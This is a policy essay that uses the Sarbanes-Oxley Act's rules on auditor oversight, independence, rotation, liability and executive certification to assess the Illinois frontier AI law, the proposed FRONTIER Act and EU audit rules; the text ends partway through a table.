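# The Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a template for mandated AI audits

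## What the Act changed after Enron, and which AI audit laws resemble it

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a US federal law on how public companies report their finances and how outside accountants check those reports. Congress passed it after a series of accounting frauds, and it ended self-regulation by American auditors. Researchers have since looked to financial auditing for lessons on auditing the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Illinois made such audits compulsory in July 2026, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would do the same nationally. Laws of this kind must settle who oversees the auditors, who may audit, which executives must sign and what the auditor must examine. The Act settled all four for company accounts, so AI audit laws can be compared with it.

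In a financial audit, accountants from an outside firm test a company's accounts against its records and against accounting rules, then sign an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. Investors and lenders rely on the opinion, but the company under audit pays for it. Enron, an energy trader in Houston, kept debts and losses in partnerships outside its own balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts year after year while also selling Enron consulting. In November 2001 Enron issued a restatement, a correction of published accounts, that erased nearly $600 million of past profit. It was bankrupt within a month. Andersen staff had shredded Enron papers, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had lost its clients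 long before then.

Enron alone did not produce the near-unanimity for which people remember the Act. In April 2002 the House passed a first reform bill by 334 votes to 90. Then in June the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted overstating its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. On 25 July the House approved the final text by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July. Its eleven titles do the following:

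- Title I creates the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors.
- Title II limits the consulting an auditor may sell to a company it audits, and makes lead partners hand over after a fixed term.
- Title III makes chief executives and chief financial officers vouch personally for their companies' reports.
- Title IV requires management to assess the company's internal controls, and an outside auditor to give an opinion on that assessment.
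- Titles V to VII deal with stock analysts' conflicts of interest, the powers of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the federal markets regulator) and a set of official studies.
- Titles VIII to XI stiffen the penalties for fraud and for destroying records, protect whistleblowers, and ask chief executives to sign the company's tax return.

### How the PCAOB polices auditors

Until 2002 the accountants' own trade group, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, ran the oversight system. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) replaced it. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation with public powers, and a firm must register with it before auditing any company listed in the United States. It writes the standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and at least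 once every three years it inspects the other firms that issue audit reports. It publishes part of each inspection report but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for twelve months. They stay private if the firm fixes the problem in that time, which gives the firm a strong reason to do so. The board can also demand documents and testimony, fine firms and individuals, and bar them from auditing public companies.

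A levy on public companies and securities dealers funds the board, so it does not have to ask Congress or the audit firms for its budget. The SEC oversees the board by appointing its five members, approving its budget and every rule, and hearing appeals from firms the board has punished. Only two of the five members may be certified accountants, which keeps the profession from regaining control of its regulator.

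Opponents challenged this half-private design in court. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the board stand but struck down the clause that had protected its members from dismissal except for cause. The board thus kept its independence from the industry but lost its independence from the government of the day. The history of QC 1000, the board's standard on how audit firms manage the quality of their own work, suggests that this matters. The board adopted the standard in 2024, postponed its start in 2025 by a year to December 2026, and eased it in 2026. A drafter who copies the PCAOB gets a supervisor whose strictness can vary with the people who appoint its members.

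### The AI measures and where they stand

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California and New York already had similar disclosure laws, but neither requires an audit. The Illinois law requires the larger developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a written set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed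 in the law, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

In the text that the Illinois General Assembly enrolled, only the framework and audit duties start in 2028. The rest begin when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, including disclosure statements on who owns the developer, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and whistleblower protections. On a plain reading, developers must also publish reports on each new model from that date. Lawyers' summaries leave some doubt about the timing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), for example, lists the model reports among the duties that start in 2028. If they do start in 2027, the first year's reports may be thin, because a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under a framework that the law does not yet require.

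The federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day. The bill was still before Congress in mid-September, when CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of it. The company had not previously backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

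The bill requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER audit | FRONTIER assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
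| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Question for the reviewer | Does the developer comply with the law's rules on frameworks and model reports? | Does it comply with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
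| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| First due (or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later) | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on the work |
| License for the reviewer | None | None | From the Department of Commerce |

The thresholds cover different companies. A laboratory that spends billions on research and sells little would be exempt from Illinois's audit, whose financial threshold counts only revenue, but could easily fall under the federal one. An established company with modest AI spending could be subject to Illinois's audit but not the federal one, provided it had trained a model above the computing threshold.

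The second layer also requires a judgment that financial auditors do not give. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore come close to certifying that a model is worth having, whereas an accountant who signs off a company's accounts does not certify that about the company. The schedule is also tight. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, the developer has 14 days to answer with a plan of correction, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate.

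If the FRONTIER Act passed, it could well displace the Illinois audit, because it would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party auditing. Lawyers would presumably argue over whether "new" covers a duty that already exists. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as strict. California and New York set no such condition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

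Two California bills introduced in 2025 also resemble the Act. The 2025 version of Senate Bill 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in civil lawsuits. The 2025 version of Assembly Bill 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. Neither bill would have required audits of frontier developers.

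### Who would police the AI auditors

The FRONTIER Act's second layer most resembles the PCAOB. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs, and applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. But while the PCAOB sets auditing standards that every registered firm follows, each IVO applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would decide whether the plan is adequate, subject to some minimum requirements. This is a sensible way to begin in a field without settled methods, but two licensed IVOs could examine the same developer and disagree, and a developer could choose the IVO with the less demanding plan.

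The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives goes further than the Act in punishing auditors. The PCAOB disciplines an auditor for bad auditing, but a client's collapse is not in itself an offense. The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license, one of which is that models the IVO verified have failed to reach acceptable mitigation. The IVO would then keep its license only if it could show that it had identified the failing and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's inaction was to blame. This rule would give an IVO good reason to record every weakness it finds, perhaps including many that do not matter.

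Mandatory revocation could also leave too few auditors. When Andersen collapsed, the number of big auditors available to the largest companies fell from five to four. The market for IVOs would start from zero, so the loss of one license might leave a developer with nobody to assess it. The bill's drafters seem to have seen this problem, since they ask the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report each year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

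Licensing would have to provide most of the discipline for IVOs, because the bill largely shields them from lawsuits. Investors can sue a financial auditor for a negligent or fraudulent opinion, but a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except in cases of death or serious injury where the plaintiff could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill also does not provide for regular inspections like the PCAOB's, although the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings and could see the papers behind a report. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of keeping their disclosure statements, so oversight of IVOs would need other funding.

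There is almost no supervision below that layer. The auditors who do the bill's yearly compliance audits don't need a license. They must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, but nobody checks either requirement in advance.

Illinois also does not license, register or inspect auditors. Levi and colleagues describe penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but these apply to the developer. A careless auditor would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under general law. The Illinois law does have one feature of the PCAOB model, industry funding, since large developers share the cost of administering it. The money goes to an emergency-management agency that receives redacted audit reports but has no stated power over the auditors.

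California's proposed register would sit between the two. It resembles the PCAOB's first function, registration, without the inspections that make registration effective. The bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated in Congress in October 2026 would require no license for evaluators. The argument for this approach is that licensing can stifle a young trade before it has enough members. The obvious argument against it is American accounting before 2002. The comparison is imperfect, because Enron's accounts passed audit even though accountants already had a trade body, state licenses and shared standards.

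### Where the analogy came from

The comparison with financial auditing is older than any of these bills. In 2022, *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on third-party audits of algorithms by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their designs differ a great deal. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold developers to account, and that much depends on the institutions around them. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, treated financial assurance as one of several models in its report on AI accountability. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, made the case for auditing the largest developers in particular. It observed that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts,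 consumer products or food, and proposed audits with deep access to developers' unpublished information.

These three works borrow explicitly from Sarbanes-Oxley, but the borrowing is much harder to find in the legislation. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act cites Sarbanes-Oxley in its audit provisions, and they share mostly vocabulary with it. The Illinois law calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that refers to a written body of rules in accounting but has no such definite meaning in AI safety. The federal bill would have IVOs report any "material weakness", a financial auditing term it does not define, and have a "lead assessment partner" sign the report. The drafters have probably read some audit law, but shared vocabulary is weak evidence that they set out to copy Sarbanes-Oxley.

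There is better evidence that the FRONTIER Act drew on laws other than Sarbanes-Oxley. Its clause on the yearly audit matches the Illinois clause almost word for word, including the list of restrictions a developer may place on an auditor's note-taking. The main change is that "standards" has become "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", perhaps because the federal drafters saw that no such standards existed. The bill openly borrows its definition of willful misconduct from an older public-health law that shields the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products from lawsuits.

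## Choosing an independent auditor: consulting bans, rotation and payment

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Some of the $27 million was for tax advice, which auditors may still sell to the companies they audit. A committee of Enron's own board later found that Andersen had also billed $5.7 million, over several years, for advice on some of Enron's off-balance-sheet partnerships. Andersen then had to judge the accounting for deals it had advised on. Anyone drafting an AI audit law has to decide whether to allow such arrangements, and the Act's independence rules are the obvious place to start.

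### What else the auditor may sell

In Title II of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Congress named eight kinds of non-audit services, meaning consulting and other work outside the audit, that a firm may not sell to a company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping and other work on the accounting records
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
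- actuarial services
- internal audit work that the company outsources
- management functions and human resources
- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB can add to the list of banned services and exempt particular cases. A company's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee its accounts, must approve any service not on the list in advance, including tax advice, and the company must disclose the approval to investors. In 2003 the SEC added a rule against rewarding audit partners for selling other services to their own audit clients.

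In 2000, the SEC had already restricted most of the consulting services that the Act bans, as Romano (2005) points out in *Quack Corporate Governance*, the best-known academic attack on the Act. The SEC had also tried and failed to ban two of them, financial systems work and outsourced internal audit, which Congress then banned.

The evidence for a ban began with the fee disclosures that the SEC ordered in 2000. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used them to test whether companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, their sample was 3,074 nonfinancial companies that filed proxy statements between February and June 2001. More than 95%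 bought other services from their auditor, which averaged about half of the auditor's total fee. Companies with high non-audit fees were more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by a cent, and less likely to fall just short. A typical company was 8% more likely to meet or just beat the forecast if its non-audit share of fees was in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter. Companies with high non-audit fees also made larger accounting adjustments than a model of their industry predicted. The study found no relationship between non-audit fees and suspiciously small rises on the previous year's profit.

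These are signs that managers adjusted profits within the rules, rather than committed fraud. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined restatements, an outcome closer to a failed audit. It compared the fees of companies that had restated their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with those of similar companies that had not. A trade-press report, *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, put the sample at 382 restating companies and 443 matched ones. Fees for financial systems work and internal audit, the two services that Congress banned after the SEC had failed to, had no statistically significant association with restatements. Fees for tax advice, which Congress left legal, were associated with fewer restatements. Fees for a residual category of unspecified services had some association with more restatements, but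 this finding is hard to turn into a list of banned services because the category doesn't identify them.

Romano concluded that the ban amounted to "legislating away a nonproblem". Of the 25 studies Romano counted on non-audit services and audit quality, 15 found no connection, one found none among the five biggest firms, and three found that the services improved audits. Only six found any harm, one of them in just one of several versions of its model. Frankel and colleagues' result, which was based on unusual accounting adjustments, disappeared when other researchers refined the model. Romano also cites a profession-sponsored panel that reviewed 126 audits in depth. In 37 of them, the auditor had also sold services other than tax work, and the panel found no case where this had damaged the audit and several where it had helped.

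That seems too strong. Such a tally treats a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none, and an average over thousands of ordinary companies tells us little about the rare client whose fees are so large that an audit firm will not challenge it. In early 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and noted that its fees might one day reach $100 million a year. The legal scholars Prentice and Spence also disputed Romano's reading of the literature in a 2007 reply, cited in Bainbridge's *Quack Corporate Governance Round II* (2011), which broadly sides with Romano. Still, the research gives little reason to think that the ban raised the quality of the average audit.

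A ban could also increase trust by improving perceived audit quality, even if actual quality stayed the same. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews studies of both. When companies disclosed unexpectedly large non-audit fees in 2001, their shares tended to do slightly worse than others that day. But disclosure might be enough to deal with that problem. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argue from their evidence that making companies publish the fees had already achieved whatever regulation could.

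For their yearly audits, the AI measures neither ban auditors from consulting for the developers they audit nor require disclosure of auditors' fees. The Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act both forbid a developer to hire an auditor if one has a financial interest in the other, and both forbid pay that depends on the audit's results. SEC rules barred both arrangements long before 2002, and as far as is known, Andersen broke neither rule at Enron. Andersen could therefore have kept both its auditing and consulting contracts with Enron if the AI clauses had applied to company accounts in 2000.

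In accounting, "financial interest" normally refers to things like shares and loans, though a court might read it broadly enough to cover a large consulting contract. Both AI clauses also let a developer pay the auditor "for its services" without limiting those services to the audit. The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, but it must list actual conflicts only for the personnel involved.

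Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms and search engines pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. The auditor must not have sold the company, in the 12 months before the audit, any non-audit services related to the matters being audited, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.

Suppose a laboratory pays a firm $2 million a year to audit its compliance with its frontier AI framework, and another $6 million to advise on its safety tests, including the test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the auditors find that test inadequate, they are criticizing their colleagues' work and risking three-quarters of the firm's income from the client. (At Enron the share was just over half.) The Illinois law would apparently allow the advisory contract, and so would the FRONTIER Act's rules for the yearly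 audit. Article 37 would forbid it if the client were a covered platform and the audit dealt with those tests. Copying Sarbanes-Oxley's list of banned services into an AI law would not clearly settle the matter. Running the tests for the laboratory looks like outsourced internal audit, which is on the list, but merely advising on them does not fit neatly under any of the eight headings, so the audit committee would have to decide.

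If the assessor were an IVO licensed under the FRONTIER Act, the answer would depend on regulations that have not been written. The bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, which must require them to report their funding sources. An IVO would also lose its license if a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry as a whole. This is potentially much stricter than Title II, which covers independence from one client at a time. An assessor with an advisory contract three times the size of its audit fee ought to fail any serious version of the test, but so might one funded entirely by assessment fees from a few giant developers. The Under Secretary will have to explain in the regulations why the second kind of dependence is acceptable.

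The bill also requires an IVO to recommend corrective actions as part of its assessment, so in its next report the IVO will be assessing safeguards that it proposed. Financial auditors routinely suggest improvements too, but they are not allowed to design the systems they audit. The regulations will also have to specify how detailed an IVO's recommendations may be.

### How long one person may lead

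Familiarity with a client can threaten an auditor's independence, as money can, so the Act requires the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to rotate off after five years. The profession's own limit had been seven. The SEC's 2003 rules bar both partners from returning for another five years. Other senior partners on the audit may serve seven years and must then take two off. The rules exempt firms with fewer than five public-company clients and fewer than ten partners if the PCAOB reviews those clients' audits at least once every three years.

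None of this requires a company to change audit firms. Congress only ordered the Comptroller General to study mandatory rotation of audit firms, and the resulting 2003 report advised waiting to see how the Act's other rules worked. The PCAOB reconsidered the idea in 2011. In July 2013 the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation, and although the bill never became law, the board dropped the idea. The European Union, by contrast, has limited audit firms to ten years with most listed companies since 2016, though extensions are possible in some cases.

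The best American evidence on changing partners comes from inspection data that the PCAOB opened to researchers. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied the years 2008 to 2014. Their sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's term, and there was little sign that a new partner improved it. After a rotation, audit hours rose and fees fell, but both effects reversed over the new partner's term. Audit firms prepared for rotations by having the next partner shadow the current one.

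Every partner in this sample worked under the five-year limit, so the study cannot measure how audits would change if one partner stayed for fifteen years. It therefore does not establish that rotation has no effect, but it does show that large firms can rotate partners without much damage. Changing the whole firm may have larger effects. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that switching audit firms or changing partners early was more disruptive than scheduled rotation and more likely to affect quality.

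Neither the Illinois audit clause nor the FRONTIER Act's provisions on audits and IVOs require rotation. Article 37 limits the auditing organization itself to ten consecutive years with one platform. Limiting how long a partner can audit the same AI company would do little harm at a firm with dozens of qualified people, but a firm with only two might be unable to comply. The SEC's exemption for small firms would therefore be worth copying along with the rule, including its condition that someone else review the work.

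The Act also restricts hiring between auditors and their clients. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit within the previous year. The ban applies to the audit firm, but it also affects the client, which loses its auditor if it hires such a person too soon. The AI audit clauses have no such waiting period, so an assessor could take a job running a laboratory's safeguards a month after judging them. Moves from laboratories to auditors probably matter more in AI, because the laboratories train so many of the specialists. SEC rules bar a client's former employees from auditing the period when they worked there, and an AI law could easily do the same for a developer's former employees.

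### Who hires and who pays

Before 2002, an auditor often dealt mainly with the executives whose figures it was checking. The Act gave a listed company's audit committee the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor, and to settle its disagreements with management. Every committee member must be an independent director, and none may take consulting fees from the company.

Romano is skeptical here too. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found no benefit from making every member independent, whether measured by business performance or accounting misconduct, and one had inconsistent results. A few found that having a director with financial expertise helped. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to appoint experts. Even so, the findings suggest that a committee can be fully independent and still not understand what its auditor tells it. This weakness would be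 more serious on the board of an AI developer, where few outside directors could tell a good test of a model's abilities from a poor one.

The AI texts require the developer to "retain" its auditor or IVO without specifying who inside the company makes the choice. The chief executive or the head of the team under audit could make it, and an unlisted developer need not have an independent audit committee. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must report the change and any recent disagreement with the old auditor. The AI audit clauses contain no comparable requirement, so a developer unhappy with a critical yearly audit could hire a different auditor for the next one without reporting the change.

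| | The Act and SEC rules | Illinois and FRONTIER yearly audits | FRONTIER assessment by an IVO | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other services to the client | Eight kinds barred; others need approval | No specific rule | Left to regulation | Barred if related to the audit, for 12 months before and after |
| Longest term | Five years for lead and reviewing partners | No limit | No limit in the bill | Ten years for the auditing organization |
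| Who chooses | Independent audit committee | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Platform |
| Pay that depends on the result | Barred | Barred | Left to regulation | Barred |

In every column, the company under review chooses its reviewer and normally pays for the review. Congress changed who signs the contract on the company's behalf, but the company still pays, so the Act offers no model for a drafter who thinks client payment is the underlying problem.

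In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the payment. A smokestack reading is also far easier to recheck than a judgment about an AI model's safeguards. But the result is much stronger than anything in the literature on consulting bans, and an AI law could copy much of the design by collecting fees from developers and letting the regulator assign auditors.

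### Who is liable when the auditor is wrong

Financial auditors also have reason to resist a client because a bad opinion can ruin them. Buyers of newly issued shares can sue the firm that certified the accounts in the offering documents, and the firm has to show that it investigated with reasonable care. Other investors can sue if the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly. In 2005 what was left of Andersen agreed to pay WorldCom's investors $65 million. Congress also capped the PCAOB's fines on a firm at $2 million per violation, or $15 million if the conduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent. Later rules have raised both caps for inflation.

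An IVO would face almost none of this, because it would be immune from claims over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. A company that lost a billion dollars of property in a catastrophe could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the assessment was dishonest.

The exception is narrow even for people who have been injured. The bill's borrowed definition of willful misconduct requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that harm will very probably outweigh any benefit, so recklessness does not qualify. An IVO that acted in line with its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance has not committed willful misconduct as a matter of law. A plaintiff may not demand documents from the IVO until the court has had the chance to dismiss the case. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making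 material misrepresentations, but its section on IVOs sets fines only for developers. The main sanction for a false report would therefore be the loss of the IVO's license.

There is a fair argument for giving assessors some protection from liability. A single catastrophe could cost more than any assessor is worth, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk, in which case nobody would apply for a license. That argument supports a cap on damages or immunity for honest mistakes, but it doesn't justify protecting reckless assessors as much as careful ones.

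The bill also gives no immunity to the auditors who carry out the yearly compliance audit, although their task is easier than an IVO's. The immunity clause names only IVOs, but the bill lets an IVO hand parts of an assessment to specialist subcontractors who "stand in the place of" the IVO. That phrase might give subcontractors the IVO's immunity or only its duties. A small laboratory of biosecurity experts would want to know which before taking the work.

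### Whether there are enough independent auditors

All these rules depend on a supply of qualified people with no ties to the client. Both AI texts require the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Most such experts learned their trade at a developer, or at an organization that depends on developers for model access. Some still hold shares in a former employer. The large accounting firms have long experience managing conflicts of interest, but they also do business with developers. In 2024, for example, PwC began reselling the business version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. A law that excluded everyone with such ties might leave no competent auditor to hire.

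Both texts make this harder by requiring a developer's framework to cover how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Developers will therefore be paying outside specialists for that work, and the same specialists are the natural candidates for the audit. A consulting ban would make each firm choose between the two jobs for any given developer. The large accounting firms do roughly the same now, but there are four of them, each with thousands of staff.

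Governments could do some of the auditing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models with public money, so no developer can threaten its income. But it has to recruit from the same small group of experts, usually for less pay, and it depends on the developers' cooperation. Paying private auditors from pooled fees would also remove the commercial pressure on them, but it would not increase the number of experts.

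The FRONTIER Act allows subcontracting, which would let several IVOs share one specialist team. A subcontractor must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO, which remains responsible for the whole assessment. The Comptroller General must report yearly on the IVO market, including how independent IVOs are from the industry, what threatens that independence and what Congress should change. The first report is due a year after enactment, when there may be very few IVOs to examine.

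The shortage is a good reason not to copy all of Title II at once, but it does little to justify having no consulting rule. A ban modelled on Article 37 would cover only advice on the matters under audit, from a year before the audit until a year after it, so a specialist could still advise one laboratory and audit another. If even this left a developer without an auditor, the regulator could grant a case-by-case exemption, as the PCAOB can, and publish the auditor's audit and consulting fees.

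## Making executives certify what they report

The Act makes two of a company's managers personally responsible for the information they report, because even an independent auditor works mostly from what managers provide. Chief executives had signed annual reports before 2002, but they could claim not to know what was in them. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told a congressional committee in February 2002 that he was not an accountant. The drafter of an AI audit law has to decide whether anyone at the developer should sign and, which is harder, what that person should vouch for.

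### The two certificates and the bonus rule

Section 302 of the Act, now in the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify six things in each annual and quarterly report:

1. They have reviewed the report.
2. As far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading.
3. As far as they know, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results.
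4. They are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that important information reaches them, evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and gave their conclusions in the report.
5. They have told the auditor and the audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and about any fraud, however small, involving managers or others with a significant role in those controls. They have also identified for the auditor any material weakness, a flaw that could let a serious error through.
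6. The report indicates whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The second and third statements depend on what the officer knows, so on their own they would reward ignorance. An officer who had never asked a question could honestly sign both. The fourth makes this much harder, because the officer also vouches for the system that is supposed to inform them of problems.

Section 906 adds a separate certificate, which Congress placed in the criminal title of the U.S. Code. Both officers certify that the report fully complies with the securities law's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. This certificate is not limited to what the officer knows, but prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report fell short. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison for a knowing falsehood, and a $5 million fine and 20 years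 for a willful one. Congress did not explain what makes a knowing falsehood willful.

Under Section 304, if misconduct leads to a restatement, both officers must repay the company any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after it first issued the faulty report, plus any profit from selling its shares in that time. They must repay it even if the misconduct was not theirs. In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any part in its accounting fraud, and he later agreed to return $2.8 million.

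### Signatures further down

Because no chief executive can personally check a multinational's books, many large companies have built a chain of internal sign-offs that the Act does not require. A factory's controller certifies its figures to the division's head of finance, who certifies to the corporate controller, who certifies to the chief financial officer.

A controller who must list exceptions before signing gets a chance to raise problems and a record of having raised them. But the chain of certifications can also protect the people at the top. A chief executive accused of knowing about a fraud can produce signed assurances from subordinates, who can in turn point to the people below them. If managers get the form on the afternoon it is due and nobody follows up on the exceptions they list, the signatures mostly serve to shift blame.

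### Whether certification works

The cleanest test of investors' reactions comes from an SEC order issued shortly before the Act. On 27 June 2002 the SEC told the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no unusual movement in share prices when companies certified, or just after the deadline for companies that had not certified. Haslem explained the result in a Florida State University press release (2007), saying the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

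Banks may have been an exception. *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs* looked only at the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares gained an extra 0.3% to 0.6% on the day they certified. Most of the effect came from banks that certified early. Outsiders find a bank's loans hard to value, so they might learn more from a signature at a bank than from one at a retailer. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, proposed that the chief executive's background also affects how much investors trust the signature.

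These studies measure whether investors learned anything new from the signatures. They cannot show whether having to sign made executives more careful beforehand, which is the better argument for the rule. Some evidence of this effect comes from India, where a 2013 law made executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. Afterwards, signs that companies were nudging profits up to round numbers faded from the annual accounts but not the quarterly ones. But the same law also tightened the rules for auditors, which could explain the difference too.

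The first chief executive to stand trial for false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital chain that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. The jury acquitted him on every count in June 2005.

Certification affected the people around Scrushy more than it affected him. Weston Smith, the finance chief in the summer of 2002, testified that he had threatened to resign rather than sign. He did sign, then went to prosecutors the following March and pleaded guilty to false certification among other charges. The certification requirement did not get the chief executive convicted, but the threat of prison may have helped break up the group that was keeping the secret.

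Section 906 cases have been rare for a law that covers thousands of companies every quarter, though no complete count seems to exist. Prosecutors can usually bring ordinary fraud charges, because proof that an officer knew the accounts were false will normally support those as well. They still use the section, however. In 2017 a jury convicted Brian Block, a former finance chief of American Realty Capital Properties, of false certification along with securities fraud.

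In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that officers' certifications appear to work better than auditors' attestations on internal controls, because the wrongdoers are usually officers rather than auditors. Cunningham wants regulators to give the certifications more weight. The argument for aiming the law at officers is plausible, but it is an inference from who commits fraud, and no study has compared the two rules directly. An executive who is already falsifying the accounts can also falsify the certificate, as two did at HealthSouth. Certification probably has the most effect on executives who are uneasy about a fraud or who would otherwise not have looked for one.

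### Who signs under the AI texts

Neither AI text requires a developer's executives to sign anything. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the lead auditor signs the yearly compliance audit. The IVO's lead partner must certify that its assessment is accurate and complete, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the regulations. No individual has to sign the developer's own documents, including its framework and its report on each new model. The law passed by the Illinois General Assembly also requires only the lead auditor's signature. Both texts require the auditor to assess how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance, but those staff don't have to certify anything. This reverses the emphasis of the Act, under which the insiders sign first and the auditor checks them.

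Both texts do forbid false statements, in different ways:

| | FRONTIER Act | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Reports on new or substantially changed models | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following the framework |
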